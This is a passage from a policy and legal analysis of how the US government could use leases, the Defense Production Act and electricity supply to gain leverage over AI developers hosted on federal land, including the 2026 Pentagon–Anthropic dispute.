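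A developer that rents a building is in a stronger position than one that buys computing as a service, because a lease is usually a property right. In *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931), the government requisitioned the electricity from a power plant at Niagara Falls, and a paper company lost water it had leased from the plant's owner. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the paper company was entitled to compensation and that *Omnia* didn't apply. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had signed a lease for Portsmouth, but a court would look at whether the agreement gives OpenAI rights over particular buildings or only a promise of capacity.

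The developer might also recover money from the tenant, if their agreement makes the tenant responsible for a government shutdown. The tenant could then try to add that cost to its own claim against the government. If the agreement instead puts that risk on the developer and requires it to keep paying rent, the tenant has lost less and the government may owe it less. The developer would be paying for a building it couldn't use, perhaps without a claim against anyone. A direct agreement with the government, such as a nondisturbance agreement, would give the developer a better chance of recovering money.

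Even if the tenant recovered all its losses, the government would still have leverage over the developer, because a developer without spare capacity would lose $6 billion from a 12-month delay.

The developer's claim would be stronger if the government used the computing power itself. In *Brooks-Scanlon Corp. v. United States* (1924), a wartime agency took over a customer's place in a contract for a ship still being built, and benefited from the customer's earlier payments and low price. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the government had taken the customer's rights and had to pay for them. A government that took over a developer's contract for computing capacity and used that capacity for its own work might have to pay the developer for the same reason.

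## Government claims on the computing power

A government that wants to use a hosted developer's computers can negotiate that right in advance, which is safer than taking the computers and arguing about compensation later. The lease or a separate contract can give the government four kinds of claim.

### Four kinds of claim

A tenant that pays **rent in computing power** supplies computing in place of some or all of the cash it owes for the land. If it stops supplying the computing, it falls behind on its rent, and the government may have grounds to end the lease.

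An **option to buy** lets the government purchase computing later but doesn't require it to. Unless the contract fixes a price and reserves capacity, the option gives the government little more than a chance to negotiate.

A **reserved share** is capacity that the operator sets aside for the government, which might pay for it or accept it as rent. The contract could let the developer use the share until the government asks for it.

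An **emergency right to displace other users** lets the government take over machines that someone else is using. It is the strongest form of priority-use claim, which is a right to use a facility's computing power ahead of its other users.

These differences affect how much computing power a developer has and how reliably it can use it. If the government reserves 10 percent of the 800-megawatt example site from the start, the developer has 720 megawatts and can plan its training runs to fit. If the government can instead demand the whole site in an emergency, the developer has all 800 megawatts on most days but can't be sure of finishing a run on time.

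### Computing as rent at Fort Bliss and Dugway

In its January 2026 solicitation, the Army asked for cash, payment in kind or both, worth at least the appraised market value of the lease, and said it aimed to maximize its financial return. The solicitation doesn't mention computing as payment, but computing can probably count as payment in kind, because 10 U.S.C. 2667 lets the Army accept services related to activities on the leased land.

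By spring, the Army was saying that it wanted computing power instead of cash. A spokesperson quoted in Truthout's *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers* said the Army would receive "a key portion of the dedicated data computation capabilities". The developers could sell the rest. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Army would use its portion for AI-driven weapons and decision-making systems. At Fort Bliss, Carlyle would use most of the capacity and the military would have a more secure part of the data center, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The Army would receive its reserved share as rent, which would combine two of the claims.

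Nobody has published the size of the share. Bisnow's *Army Taps KKR And Carlyle For $4B Of Data Centers* describes it only as a percentage of each facility's capacity, and the spokesperson told Truthout that the "specific lease economics" were still under negotiation. A May letter from the local congresswoman to the Army indicated that the two sides hadn't yet signed a term sheet (Escobar, 2026, *Rep. Escobar Letter to SECARMY on Fort Bliss Data Center*).

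It isn't clear whether the Army and Carlyle have signed a lease for the Fort Bliss land. In These Times' *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom* (December 7, 2026) cites a Military.com report that they have, but EconoTimes' *Army Opens Nine Sites to Power and Data Center Proposals*, published a week earlier, mentions only the exclusive negotiations that began in March.

A percentage of the computing power could become much more valuable than a fixed amount as a site grows. The Army hopes to start with about 100 megawatts of computing at Fort Bliss in 2027, and expects the complex to need 3 gigawatts of electricity by 2029. Ten percent would be 10 megawatts at first and as much as 300 megawatts later. If the Army had agreed to a fixed 10 megawatts, its share would fall to about a third of one percent of the 3 gigawatts.

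The lease also has to define "capacity", which could mean working computers or only space with power and cooling. At the example site, filling 80 megawatts of space with chips would cost another $2 billion. The spokesperson's wording suggests that the Army expects working computers, but the site's tenants, Carlyle and CyrusOne, may not own any chips. They can't promise the Army a share of an AI developer's chips unless the developer agrees.

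If the Army does get working computers, the lease should also specify who replaces them. Otherwise the Army could spend most of a 50-year term with chips too old to be useful.

### How much computing the rent could buy

Land is cheap compared with computing, so market rent alone probably wouldn't buy a large share of the computing power. A year of computing at the example site costs about $5.9 billion: $4 billion for chip depreciation, $1.5 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for electricity. That is about $7.4 million a year per megawatt, or $590 million a year for a 10 percent share.

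Now suppose that the 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss were worth $1 million an acre, which is a very generous price for desert, and that the yearly rent was 8 percent of the land's value:

1,384 × $1 million × 0.08 = about $110 million a year

The appraised rent would pay for about 15 megawatts of working computers, or half a percent of a 3-gigawatt site. That rent is only a minimum, and the Army could ask for more, especially if building on a base lets a company start sooner. If the Army announces a share of 10 or 20 percent, it will matter whether that share includes the chips.

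Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the Army got a fair price. Rent paid in computing is harder to compare with an appraisal than cash rent, because its value depends on the price of an hour on a particular chip, which may fall quickly as newer chips arrive. Tyson Slocum of the consumer group Public Citizen told Truthout he worried that developers could get a "sweetheart deal".

The Army seems to want something different from its next group of sites. In its November solicitation for nine more bases, it asks for lease payments and a resilient energy supply and excludes proposals for a data center alone, according to EconoTimes. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* that a developer would have to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid failed. The Army could have this claim on the site's electricity without any right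 to use the computers.

### Weaker claims at other sites

The Air Force has kept the option to buy computing power from the data centers planned for its bases, but it doesn't have to buy any. A purchase would need a separate agreement, so the lease alone wouldn't give it any computing power. This is easier for a developer to accept than a reserved share, because a lender can see that the government won't take capacity without paying for it.

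At Oak Ridge, the Department of Energy asked for even less. It aimed only at "identifying opportunities" to support the national laboratory's computing. Another objective was infrastructure that would give priority to the laboratory's "sovereign AI capabilities", a phrase the objective didn't define. But the solicitation didn't oblige the department to buy anything, and the project had to be viable without a government commitment. The department planned to consider each bidder's "return to the Government" when choosing a winner, so a company could presumably have improved its chances by offering computing time.

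### The Civil Reserve Air Fleet

The US military has had a contractual right to call on private airlines since the 1950s. Airlines that join the Civil Reserve Air Fleet promise to provide planes and crews when the military needs more than its own. In return, they can compete for the government's peacetime passenger and cargo business. They must generally commit at least 30 percent of their suitable passenger planes, or 15 percent of their suitable cargo planes, with four crews for each.

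The head of U.S. Transportation Command can activate the Civil Reserve Air Fleet with the defense secretary's approval. Activation has three stages, from a regional crisis to a national mobilization, and each makes more planes available. Airlines have a day or two to respond. They continue to operate the planes, while the military assigns the missions and pays for the flights.

The military activated the fleet in the Gulf War of 1990–91, when civilian planes carried roughly two-thirds of the troops and a quarter of the air cargo, and again for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In August 2021 it called up 18 planes from six airlines to help with the evacuation from Afghanistan. The planes carried people onward from bases in other countries and didn't fly into Kabul.

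A government could copy much of the military's arrangement with airlines to secure computing power. It could promise to buy computing in normal times in exchange for a right to more in an emergency, taking 80 megawatts at the first stage and the whole site only at the last. It would need to sign with the AI developer, just as the military signs with airlines rather than airports. The developer's engineers would then keep running the machines, which avoids the main difficulty with a step-in.

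A training cluster is harder to share than a fleet of planes. An airline that gives up a tenth of its planes can still fly most of its routes, but a developer that gives up a tenth of its chips in the middle of a training run may have to stop the whole run and reorganize it.

### Displacing commercial rocket launches

Companies that launch rockets from federal sites can also lose their launch slots to the government. Under 51 U.S.C. 50910, once the government has committed to a launch date, it can displace a commercial launch only for an "imperative national need". The defense secretary or the head of NASA must make that decision personally, after consulting the transportation secretary. Within seven days, Congress must receive a report that explains the decision and gives a schedule for promptly launching the displaced payload.

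The company doesn't have to pay the government for services that relate only to the missed launch. But the section doesn't compensate it for lost revenue or satellite storage, so the company bears most of the cost of the delay unless another agreement covers it.

There is no well-known case of an official formally using this power. Range officials can usually resolve a conflict by adjusting the schedule instead. Requiring a cabinet-level decision and a report to Congress probably also discourages casual use. The same two requirements would be valuable in a data center lease, because without them a base commander who was short of computing power might declare an emergency.

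### A 30-day call at the example site

Suppose the developer is 40 days into a 90-day training run that uses the whole example site, and the government calls on all 800 megawatts for 30 days. The run now takes at least 120 days. If checking the machines and restarting the run takes three days, the total is 123 days, plus the time to repeat any work done since the last saved copy.

A month's delay costs the developer $0.5 billion, as before. The table assumes that each restart takes three days and that the developer has no spare capacity elsewhere.

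| Government's call | Length of training run | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | $0 |
| 80 MW for 30 days | About 99 days | $0.15 billion |
| 800 MW for 30 days | 123 days | $0.55 billion |
| 800 MW for three separate periods of 10 days | 129 days | $0.65 billion |

In the second row, the developer loses only three days' worth of computing. It spends the other six days reorganizing the run, once when it gives up the 80 megawatts and again when it gets them back. A contract should therefore limit the number of calls as well as the number of days.

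With enough spare capacity at its other sites, the developer could continue the run there, perhaps losing a week instead of a month.

One 30-day call on the chips would cost the developer far less than the $18 billion it could lose if the government ended the lease. But the threat of a call is more believable, because the government gets a month of computing by carrying it out. If the developer put the chance of a call at 50 percent, it should accept a demand costing up to about $0.28 billion to avoid one. This leverage gives officials a reason to invent an emergency, so the developer would want "emergency" defined narrowly. Officials could also call on the chips just to pause a training run that worried them.

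### Inference, training and classified work

Inference (running a finished model to answer requests) is technically the easiest work to displace. Most requests are short and independent of one another, so the developer can send new ones to another data center. It can also give up a tenth of its chips while the rest keep working. But if its other data centers are full, customers will notice slower answers or failures almost immediately.

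People outside the company may not notice when a training run stops. The developer can save its work and wait, so the harm from a month's pause is a delayed model and a month of depreciation on the chips. Training is harder to move than inference because it needs a large number of chips on one fast network.

Classified work needs cleared staff, separate networks and a building that security officials have approved, so the Army couldn't simply load secret targeting data onto a developer's machines in an emergency. It might also have to destroy any drives that had held the data before giving the machines back. A right to displace commercial users is therefore not much use for classified work unless someone has already prepared part of the site for it.

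A reserved share in a secure part of the building avoids these problems, which may be why the Army wants one at Fort Bliss. It also suits work that has to run all the time. The base's commanding general said the data center could hold the database of every soldier's pay and entitlements, according to The Texas Tribune. But the developer probably couldn't borrow the secure machines when the Army wasn't using them, so expensive chips might sit idle.

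### If the contract doesn't say who pays

If the ground lease lets the government displace other users but doesn't mention payment, the tenant would have trouble arguing that the government had taken its property, because it agreed to the clause. It could argue that the parties always meant the government to pay, and a court would have to infer their intent from the rest of the lease.

The developer's position depends on its own lease. If the tenant promised it 800 megawatts without exceptions, the developer could stop paying for the month and perhaps claim damages. The tenant would then lose at least $125 million and might be unable to recover it from the government. If the developer's lease is subject to everything in the ground lease, the developer bears the $0.55 billion. It may be able to pass some of that on to customers, because their contracts often excuse a company from delivering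 when a government order prevents it.

If neither lease includes a right to displace, the government can't create one by declaring an emergency. It would need the developer's consent or a statute, such as the Defense Production Act.

Copying the launch law wouldn't help the developer much. It would excuse the tenant from a month's ground rent, about $9 million even at the generous land price assumed for Fort Bliss, but the developer would still have lost $550 million.

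## The Defense Production Act and what hosting adds to it

The US government can try to demand computing from an AI developer under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War law, even if its lease gives it no right to the developer's computers. The act covers companies on private land as well as tenants on federal land, so the government already has some of the powers it might want from a lease. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It never carried out the threat, so no court has decided how much control the act gives the government over an AI model.

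### What the act allows

The Defense Production Act's best-established power lets the president put certain orders first. Federal agencies rate these orders DX or DO. DX orders go ahead of DO orders, and both go ahead of unrated ones. A company that receives a rated order generally has to accept it, deliver on time even if other customers must wait, and put the same rating on its own orders for whatever the job requires. It charges its usual price. Willful refusal is a crime. The maximum fine is only $10,000, but executives could also face up to a year in prison.

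A rated order would usually move the government's requests to the front of an AI developer's queue (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*). A company can refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. A developer that sells only answers from its models could therefore argue that it doesn't supply raw computing power.

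If that argument failed, the developer would at least get paid. Supplying a month of computing at the example site costs about $0.49 billion. If the government paid that much for all 800 megawatts for 30 days, the payment would cover most of the $0.55 billion the developer would lose from the interruption. An unpaid call under a lease would be much harsher on the developer.

The act also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. Facilities include buildings, so an allocation order could require a data center to set aside capacity for government work. The government used this power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but has rarely used it otherwise. Before rationing a material across the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that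 the government can't meet defense needs without seriously disrupting that market.

Another part of the act provides money. In July 2025 Congress set aside $1 billion for purchases under the act, available until September 30, 2027, with no further conditions in the law. The administration has been spending it on pipelines, coal plants and power lines, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). In 2026 President Trump gave the energy secretary, and later the interior secretary, authority to offer companies financial incentives under the act. Their departments are the landlords at Portsmouth and Townsite. Either department could presumably help pay for a site's power supply, then threaten to withhold the money.

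The government can also use the act to demand information. The Biden administration relied on this power in a 2023 executive order, since rescinded, that required AI companies to report on their training runs, safety tests and handling of model weights. A host government could ask for the same reports in a lease, but only from its own tenants.

Finally, if a developer has to break a promise to a customer because of a rated order, the act prevents the customer from collecting damages. But this protection doesn't make the government pay the company's other costs. In *Hercules Inc. v. United States* (1996), the government had used the act to order two manufacturers to produce Agent Orange, a herbicide used in the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court held that the government didn't have to reimburse them for the cost of veterans' lawsuits.

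### In force until December 11

Most of the act is temporary. It would have expired on September 30, 2026, but a government funding law signed on September 2 moved the date to December 11. The only change that law makes to the act is the new expiration date, according to the Congressional Record text published by GovInfo, so the president's powers are the same as before. Congress doesn't appear to have passed another extension by early December.

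Congress has let the act lapse before, most recently in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones. The law firm Haynes Boone says they can arguably still place new rated orders under contracts that already have a rating. If so, a government that had signed a rated contract for computing before a lapse would be better off than one with no contract. The protection from liability never expires, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

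The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill in Congress that would extend the Defense Production Act by five years and amend some of its powers. By contrast, a priority-use claim in a 50-year lease doesn't depend on Congress to renew it.

### Seizing a plant or a network

The original act allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, so the government can't use today's DPA to take ownership of a developer's chips. It would have to use another law, and two older ones might help.

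One is 50 U.S.C. 3816, which comes from the 1948 law on the military draft and has no expiration date. The president can order articles or materials that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons program. The order must tell the company that it is being placed under this law. If the company refuses, fails to deliver on time or won't supply the right quality, the president can take immediate possession of its plant and have a government agency run it. The government must pay fair compensation. A company official who willfully refuses can go to prison for up to three years.

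This was the other seizure statute whose conditions President Truman's lawyers admitted the government hadn't met when he took the steel mills. They would be hard to meet for AI too. Chips made for a weapons system are clearly articles, but access to a model is more like a service, and Anthropic sells Claude mainly to civilians. The government would have a better case if Congress had paid for a separate military model and the developer had then refused to deliver it. Even then, the government would have trouble operating the site without the developer's engineers.

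The other law, section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, lets the government close wire communication facilities or take control of them, with compensation, after the president proclaims a war or a threat of war. A national emergency is enough for radio stations.

A data center mainly does calculations, so a court might not accept that the whole building is a communications facility. The fiber-optic cables connecting it to the outside world fit that description better. Closing them would cut off customers of models running there, but a training run contained within the site might continue.

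### "Any lawful use"

The Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to an appeals court order excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work, but it still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon originally accepted these terms.

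In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until February 27 to accept. He also threatened to invoke the DPA. Anthropic refused on February 26. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work too.

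Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about who should decide on uses of Claude that the law allows. Anthropic wanted assurances in its contract that the military would not use Claude for two such uses. The Pentagon thought a supplier shouldn't have a veto over lawful military operations.

### Could the act have changed Claude?

In an analysis published the day after the meeting, Rozenshtein distinguishes two demands the Pentagon might have made. It could have asked for the same Claude without the contractual restrictions, or asked Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove the restrictions from the model itself.

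If the Pentagon wanted only different contract terms, it could argue that it was ordering an existing product, because the weights and abilities would be the same. It could also rely on the president's power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary for national defense. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions were part of the service, and that it didn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. It could add that the Pentagon was refusing its regular terms of sale, although the Commerce Department could override that objection.

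It isn't clear whether the act lets the government force a company to make something new. Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, have interpreted it that way. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, has argued that Congress would have needed to grant this power clearly, and didn't. His argument is supported by the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, under which courts are skeptical when the government finds a vast power in ambiguous wording. The Court recently used the doctrine against the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

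Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favored the government on the contract terms. Retraining would be harder to justify, because a retrained Claude looks much more like a new product. The government's one textual argument for retraining is that the act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item, which might cover retraining a model.

The closest comparison is the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which only helps courts carry out powers they already have. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of the requests because Congress had chosen not to give the government that power. The DPA does let the government compel companies, so the Pentagon would have started from a stronger position than the FBI.

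Forced retraining would also raise a free speech question. Courts haven't settled whether training decisions are like an editor's choices. If they are, an order to remove a model's refusals might compel a company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that the First Amendment protects some decisions about what an algorithm shows people, but several justices questioned how far that principle extends.

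An order to drop the contract terms therefore had a reasonable chance of being upheld in court, while an order to retrain Claude probably had a poor one. Anthropic couldn't safely have refused either order while waiting for a final ruling, because refusing could be a crime. Rozenshtein expected that the company would have had to obey under protest and ask a court for emergency relief.

A DPA order would also have contradicted the Pentagon's description of Anthropic as a risk to its supply chain, because it would have implied that the military needed Claude.

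### The blacklist and the courts

The government eventually stopped buying from Anthropic instead of trying to compel it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Trump and Hegseth took three measures on February 27 and March 3. They designated the company a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

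Taken literally, the ban would have covered Amazon and Google, which are defense contractors and supply much of Anthropic's computing. The government could therefore threaten a developer's access to computing without owning any of the land under the data centers.

The Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Because the department had relied on two separate laws, Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts, and it got opposite results:

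| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law used by the Pentagon | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Early ruling | March 26: blocked the government's measures during the case | April 8: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: set the designation aside | September 25: upheld the designation, 2 to 1 |

In San Francisco, Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for speech that the First Amendment protects. That claim was central to the July hearing (Parloff 2026, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*). Judge Rita Lin issued the March injunction, and the administration appealed it (Metz, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*). By August the government had submitted its internal justification for the measures. Lin wrote that "the record is slim" and ruled for Anthropic.

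The appeals court in Washington weighed the interests differently in April, setting "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a conflict, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. At the May hearing, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability was itself a reason to let the Pentagon avoid a supplier it didn't trust. The third, Karen LeCraft Henderson, strongly criticized Hegseth's decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

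In September, the same two judges held, over Henderson's dissent, that the department had ample support for treating the continued use of Claude in its systems as a national security risk under the law. According to Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority found that Hegseth had stayed within the limits of the statute and the Constitution because weighing the risks of a new technology was part of his job.

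In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) supports the Pentagon's side, arguing that a military that depends on an AI supplier can't plan an operation with confidence if the supplier decides which lawful uses to allow. This is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude for unrelated civilian work, which the original ban would have done.

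Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the September ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that Secretary Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticized the judges for basing key parts of the ruling on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

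On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case. The court hadn't yet decided, so the September ruling is still the latest. The panel delayed that ruling's formal effect, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). But the court had never suspended the designation, so the delay probably didn't restore Anthropic's access to military work.

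These rulings are about when the government may refuse to use a company's product. They don't settle whether it could have forced Anthropic to supply one. The dispute does show that a frontier developer may give up a $200 million contract, and risk losing much more, over two restrictions it considers important.

### The Nvidia report

In November 2026 The Washington Post, citing three people, reported that Hegseth and other Pentagon leaders had considered whether threatening to use the DPA could put pressure on Nvidia's board. Jensen Huang had resigned as head of Nvidia, and the administration wanted him back. The board reinstated him 11 days after he resigned. Cook (2026) reported in *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia* that a Pentagon official said the discussions "never happened".

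Trump said publicly that he had been in touch with the board and had "convinced them" to bring Huang back, but this doesn't confirm that anyone mentioned the DPA.

The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* notes that the act doesn't let the president choose a company's chief executive. But an unnamed official told the Post that the government could use the act to make Nvidia shift more production to military projects, which would reduce the company's profits. If the report is accurate, officials considered using a lawful order to get something they had no legal power to demand. A landlord can misuse its rights under a lease in the same way.

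### If the Pentagon had been Anthropic's landlord

If Anthropic had been training Claude at the example site in February 2026, on land that a site tenant leased from the Army, the Pentagon could have threatened its access to the site as well as its $200 million contract. Losing the site would have cost Anthropic at least $1 billion, five times the value of the contract, and as much as $18 billion, depending on its spare capacity and on who bore the loss on the buildings.

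The Pentagon would still have needed a legal way to end the lease. Refusing to sell Claude on new terms doesn't breach a data center lease, so the threat would have been strongest if the Army had kept its statutory power to revoke the lease at any time.

Hegseth also gave Anthropic only three days, and evicting a tenant through the courts would take months. Moving faster might have hurt the Pentagon, which was using Claude during a military conflict and allowed 180 days to remove it. If the same site had also been running Claude for the military, shutting it down at once could have cut off the military's access.

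The court cases might also have gone differently. Judges could have treated a revoked lease as a financial loss and sent the tenant to the Court of Federal Claims. But the April order's concern about judges managing how the military gets its AI might have carried less weight, because letting a tenant stay on the land wouldn't force the military to use anything. Anthropic could also have argued that the government was punishing its speech. A district court might still have heard that claim, because it doesn't depend on the lease.

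The lease would have helped the Pentagon with some demands much more than others:

| Demand | Under the DPA alone | What hosting could add |
|---|---|---|
| Put military requests to Claude first | Well established | Better knowledge of how much capacity exists |
| Use the site's computers for military work | Possible, but largely untested | A contractual right, if the lease includes one |
| Supply Claude without usage restrictions | Disputed | Nothing, unless Anthropic had agreed to such terms |
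| Retrain Claude | Doubtful | No legal right |

The largest advantage would be an existing contract. If the tenant and Anthropic had already agreed to supply computing as rent, Anthropic couldn't easily claim that it doesn't supply computing. The parties would also have settled the price and terms of use before any dispute began. An ordinary ground lease wouldn't provide this advantage, because the government supplies land under it and doesn't order anything to which it could assign a priority rating.

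Hosting would also give officials physical access. If Anthropic had accepted an order to reserve machines for the military, someone at the site could check whether it had reserved them. The Pentagon might also find it easier to disconnect the site than a private data center, though it would still need the right to do so.

The Pentagon would also know more about the developer's computing capacity. A developer that receives a rated order might reply that its computers are already fully used. As landlord, the Pentagon would have approved the buildings and followed each phase of construction, so it would have a rough idea of how much capacity the site should have. It wouldn't know how the developer was using the chips, but it could ask better questions than an agency that had never seen the site.

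None of this would give the Pentagon a right to a retrained model. Anthropic's engineers decide how to train Claude, and hosting their compute would give the Pentagon no additional authority over them. At most, it could make it harder for Anthropic to refuse.

The Pentagon might not need those engineers if it obtained a readable copy of the weights. Researchers have removed much of the safety training from openly available models with a little further training, so another company could probably do the same to Claude. But a right to enter a building doesn't include a right to copy what its occupants store there, and the saved weights might be encrypted.

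## Control through the electricity supply

On the timetable assumed earlier, the computers at the example site would keep running for nine months while the tenant was being evicted. A utility can shut down the same site in seconds by opening a circuit breaker. But whoever controls the breaker usually needs a legal reason to open it, and nearly all the accepted reasons concern electricity, not how a customer trains its models.

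### Sellers and regulators

A government that sells electricity, directly or through a local utility, can bargain over the price, the start date and its right to interrupt the supply. These terms bind only its customers, but they can be on private land. A government that regulates electricity can set rules for every large user in its territory, including those that buy from private companies.

Companies other than the developer may control a site's electricity supply, even when the government hosts the training compute. At Portsmouth, AEP Ohio owns the power lines and a company called PJM runs the regional grid, which covers all or part of 13 states. To cut off power there, federal officials would need an order that those companies had to obey.

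Utilities generally have a duty to serve the customers in their territory. They can disconnect a customer for reasons such as unpaid bills, danger or a shortage, but not for refusing a safety test. If a seller were free to cut off a developer's power, the threat would be easy to believe because the seller would lose much less than the developer. A month without electricity at the example site would cost the seller about $35 million in sales and the developer about $550 million.

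### What a power cut does to a training run

A developer that saves its training run every 30 minutes loses an average of 15 minutes' work in a sudden power cut. At the example site, that work is worth less than $200,000. Restarting costs far more, because staff have to restore the cooling, test the chips and the network, replace failed parts and load the saved copy. The figures in the table are based on an assumed restart time of three days, as in the earlier calculation for emergency calls on the computers.

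| Power cut | Delay to the run | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | About 3 days | $51 million |
| 1 day | About 4 days | $67 million |
| 30 days | About 33 days | $550 million |
| 1 hour, twice a week for four weeks | About 24 days | $407 million |

In the last row, an eight-hour power outage does about three-quarters as much damage as a month-long one. A supplier with an unlimited right to make short interruptions could nearly stop a training run while delivering power almost all the time. These interruptions would do much less damage to a developer that could restart in a few hours.

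With half an hour's warning of a power cut, a developer could also save its progress and lose almost no work. To resume training, it needs the weights and some records of how they have been changing. For a model with a trillion weights, these might take up 16 terabytes, which a storage system that writes 100 gigabytes a second can save in under three minutes.

A sudden cut can also endanger other customers, because supply and demand on the grid must balance from moment to moment. On July 22, 2026, 3.8 gigawatts of demand, including data centers in Northern Virginia, dropped off PJM's grid at once. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) describes this as the largest such event in PJM's history. A grid operator would much rather have an 800-megawatt site reduce its demand gradually.

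### The Tennessee Valley Authority and xAI

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is a federal corporation that sells electricity to more than 150 local power companies in the Southeast. Data centers accounted for 18 percent of its industrial load in 2025, according to Axios' *TVA pledges to tackle "electric rate fairness" as data center demand surges* (2026).

xAI's cluster in Memphis, one of the best-known AI training clusters, gets its grid power through the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW). MLGW (2024) wrote in August that it would charge xAI the same rates as similar customers. It encouraged the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) to approve the supply on condition that xAI agree to reduce its consumption when asked (demand response).

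The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) board has to approve any project that needs more than 100 megawatts, and Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW) had requested 150 for xAI, the Memphis Flyer reported. The board approved the request on November 7, 2024. TVA's chief executive at the time, Jeff Lyash, said TVA had an obligation to serve, so it could set conditions but couldn't refuse. According to Louisville Public Media's *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement* (2024), xAI committed to installing large batteries and to being able to cut its power use within 30 minutes of a request from TVA, once the facility was complete.

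These terms may let TVA turn off xAI's grid supply completely. A person familiar with the company's thinking told Hardiman, in *TVA board to vote on powering xAI*, that xAI planned to cut its grid load to zero if the grid was under stress. But losing grid power wouldn't necessarily have stopped the computers. Gas turbines at the site were already supplying part of the power, according to E&E News' *TVA backs Elon Musk plan to power ‘world’s largest supercomputer’*.

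TVA was in a good position to bargain when it gave its approval, because xAI had already installed computers that needed more electricity and so had a strong reason to accept conditions. TVA used this position to protect its grid. The known terms don't concern what xAI trains or how it tests its models, and such a condition would have been hard to reconcile with the obligation Lyash described.

In August 2026, TVA's board changed how it charges data centers, approving new wholesale rates meant to stop households and manufacturers from subsidizing them (TVA, 2026). WFAE's *TVA welcomes data centers, but at a price* (2026) put the increase at about 10 percent, phased in over three years from October 1, with a new upfront cost for large customers.

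The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy complained in *TVA's Data Center Rate* (2026) that the public had seen only one slide about the new rate. The slide didn't give a minimum contract length or a fee for leaving early. Both would affect TVA's leverage as well as its finances, because a developer that owed a large exit fee would find it harder to leave if TVA made a demand it didn't want to meet.

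The president has some influence over TVA through its board. In 2025 President Trump fired several directors, which left the board without the quorum it needed to create new rates, and TVA shelved its first plan for a data center rate, according to Knox News' *TVA could raise data centers' rates*. A president could presumably appoint directors who are tougher on a particular developer, but the developer could sue. In *Thacker v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (2019), the Supreme Court held that people can generally sue TVA over its commercial activities as they could sue a private company, so sovereign immunity would protect TVA less than it protects the Department of Energy as a landlord.

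Four other federal agencies, the power marketing administrations, sell electricity from federal dams, mainly to public utilities and cooperatives. The Bonneville Power Administration supplies utilities in the Pacific Northwest, some of which serve large data centers. Under a 1980 law, it charges a separate and usually higher rate for new loads of 10 average megawatts or more, so the utilities often buy power for those loads elsewhere. Bonneville probably has more leverage through transmission. It owns most of the region's high-voltage lines, and a new data center may have to wait years for a connection.

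### Emergency orders

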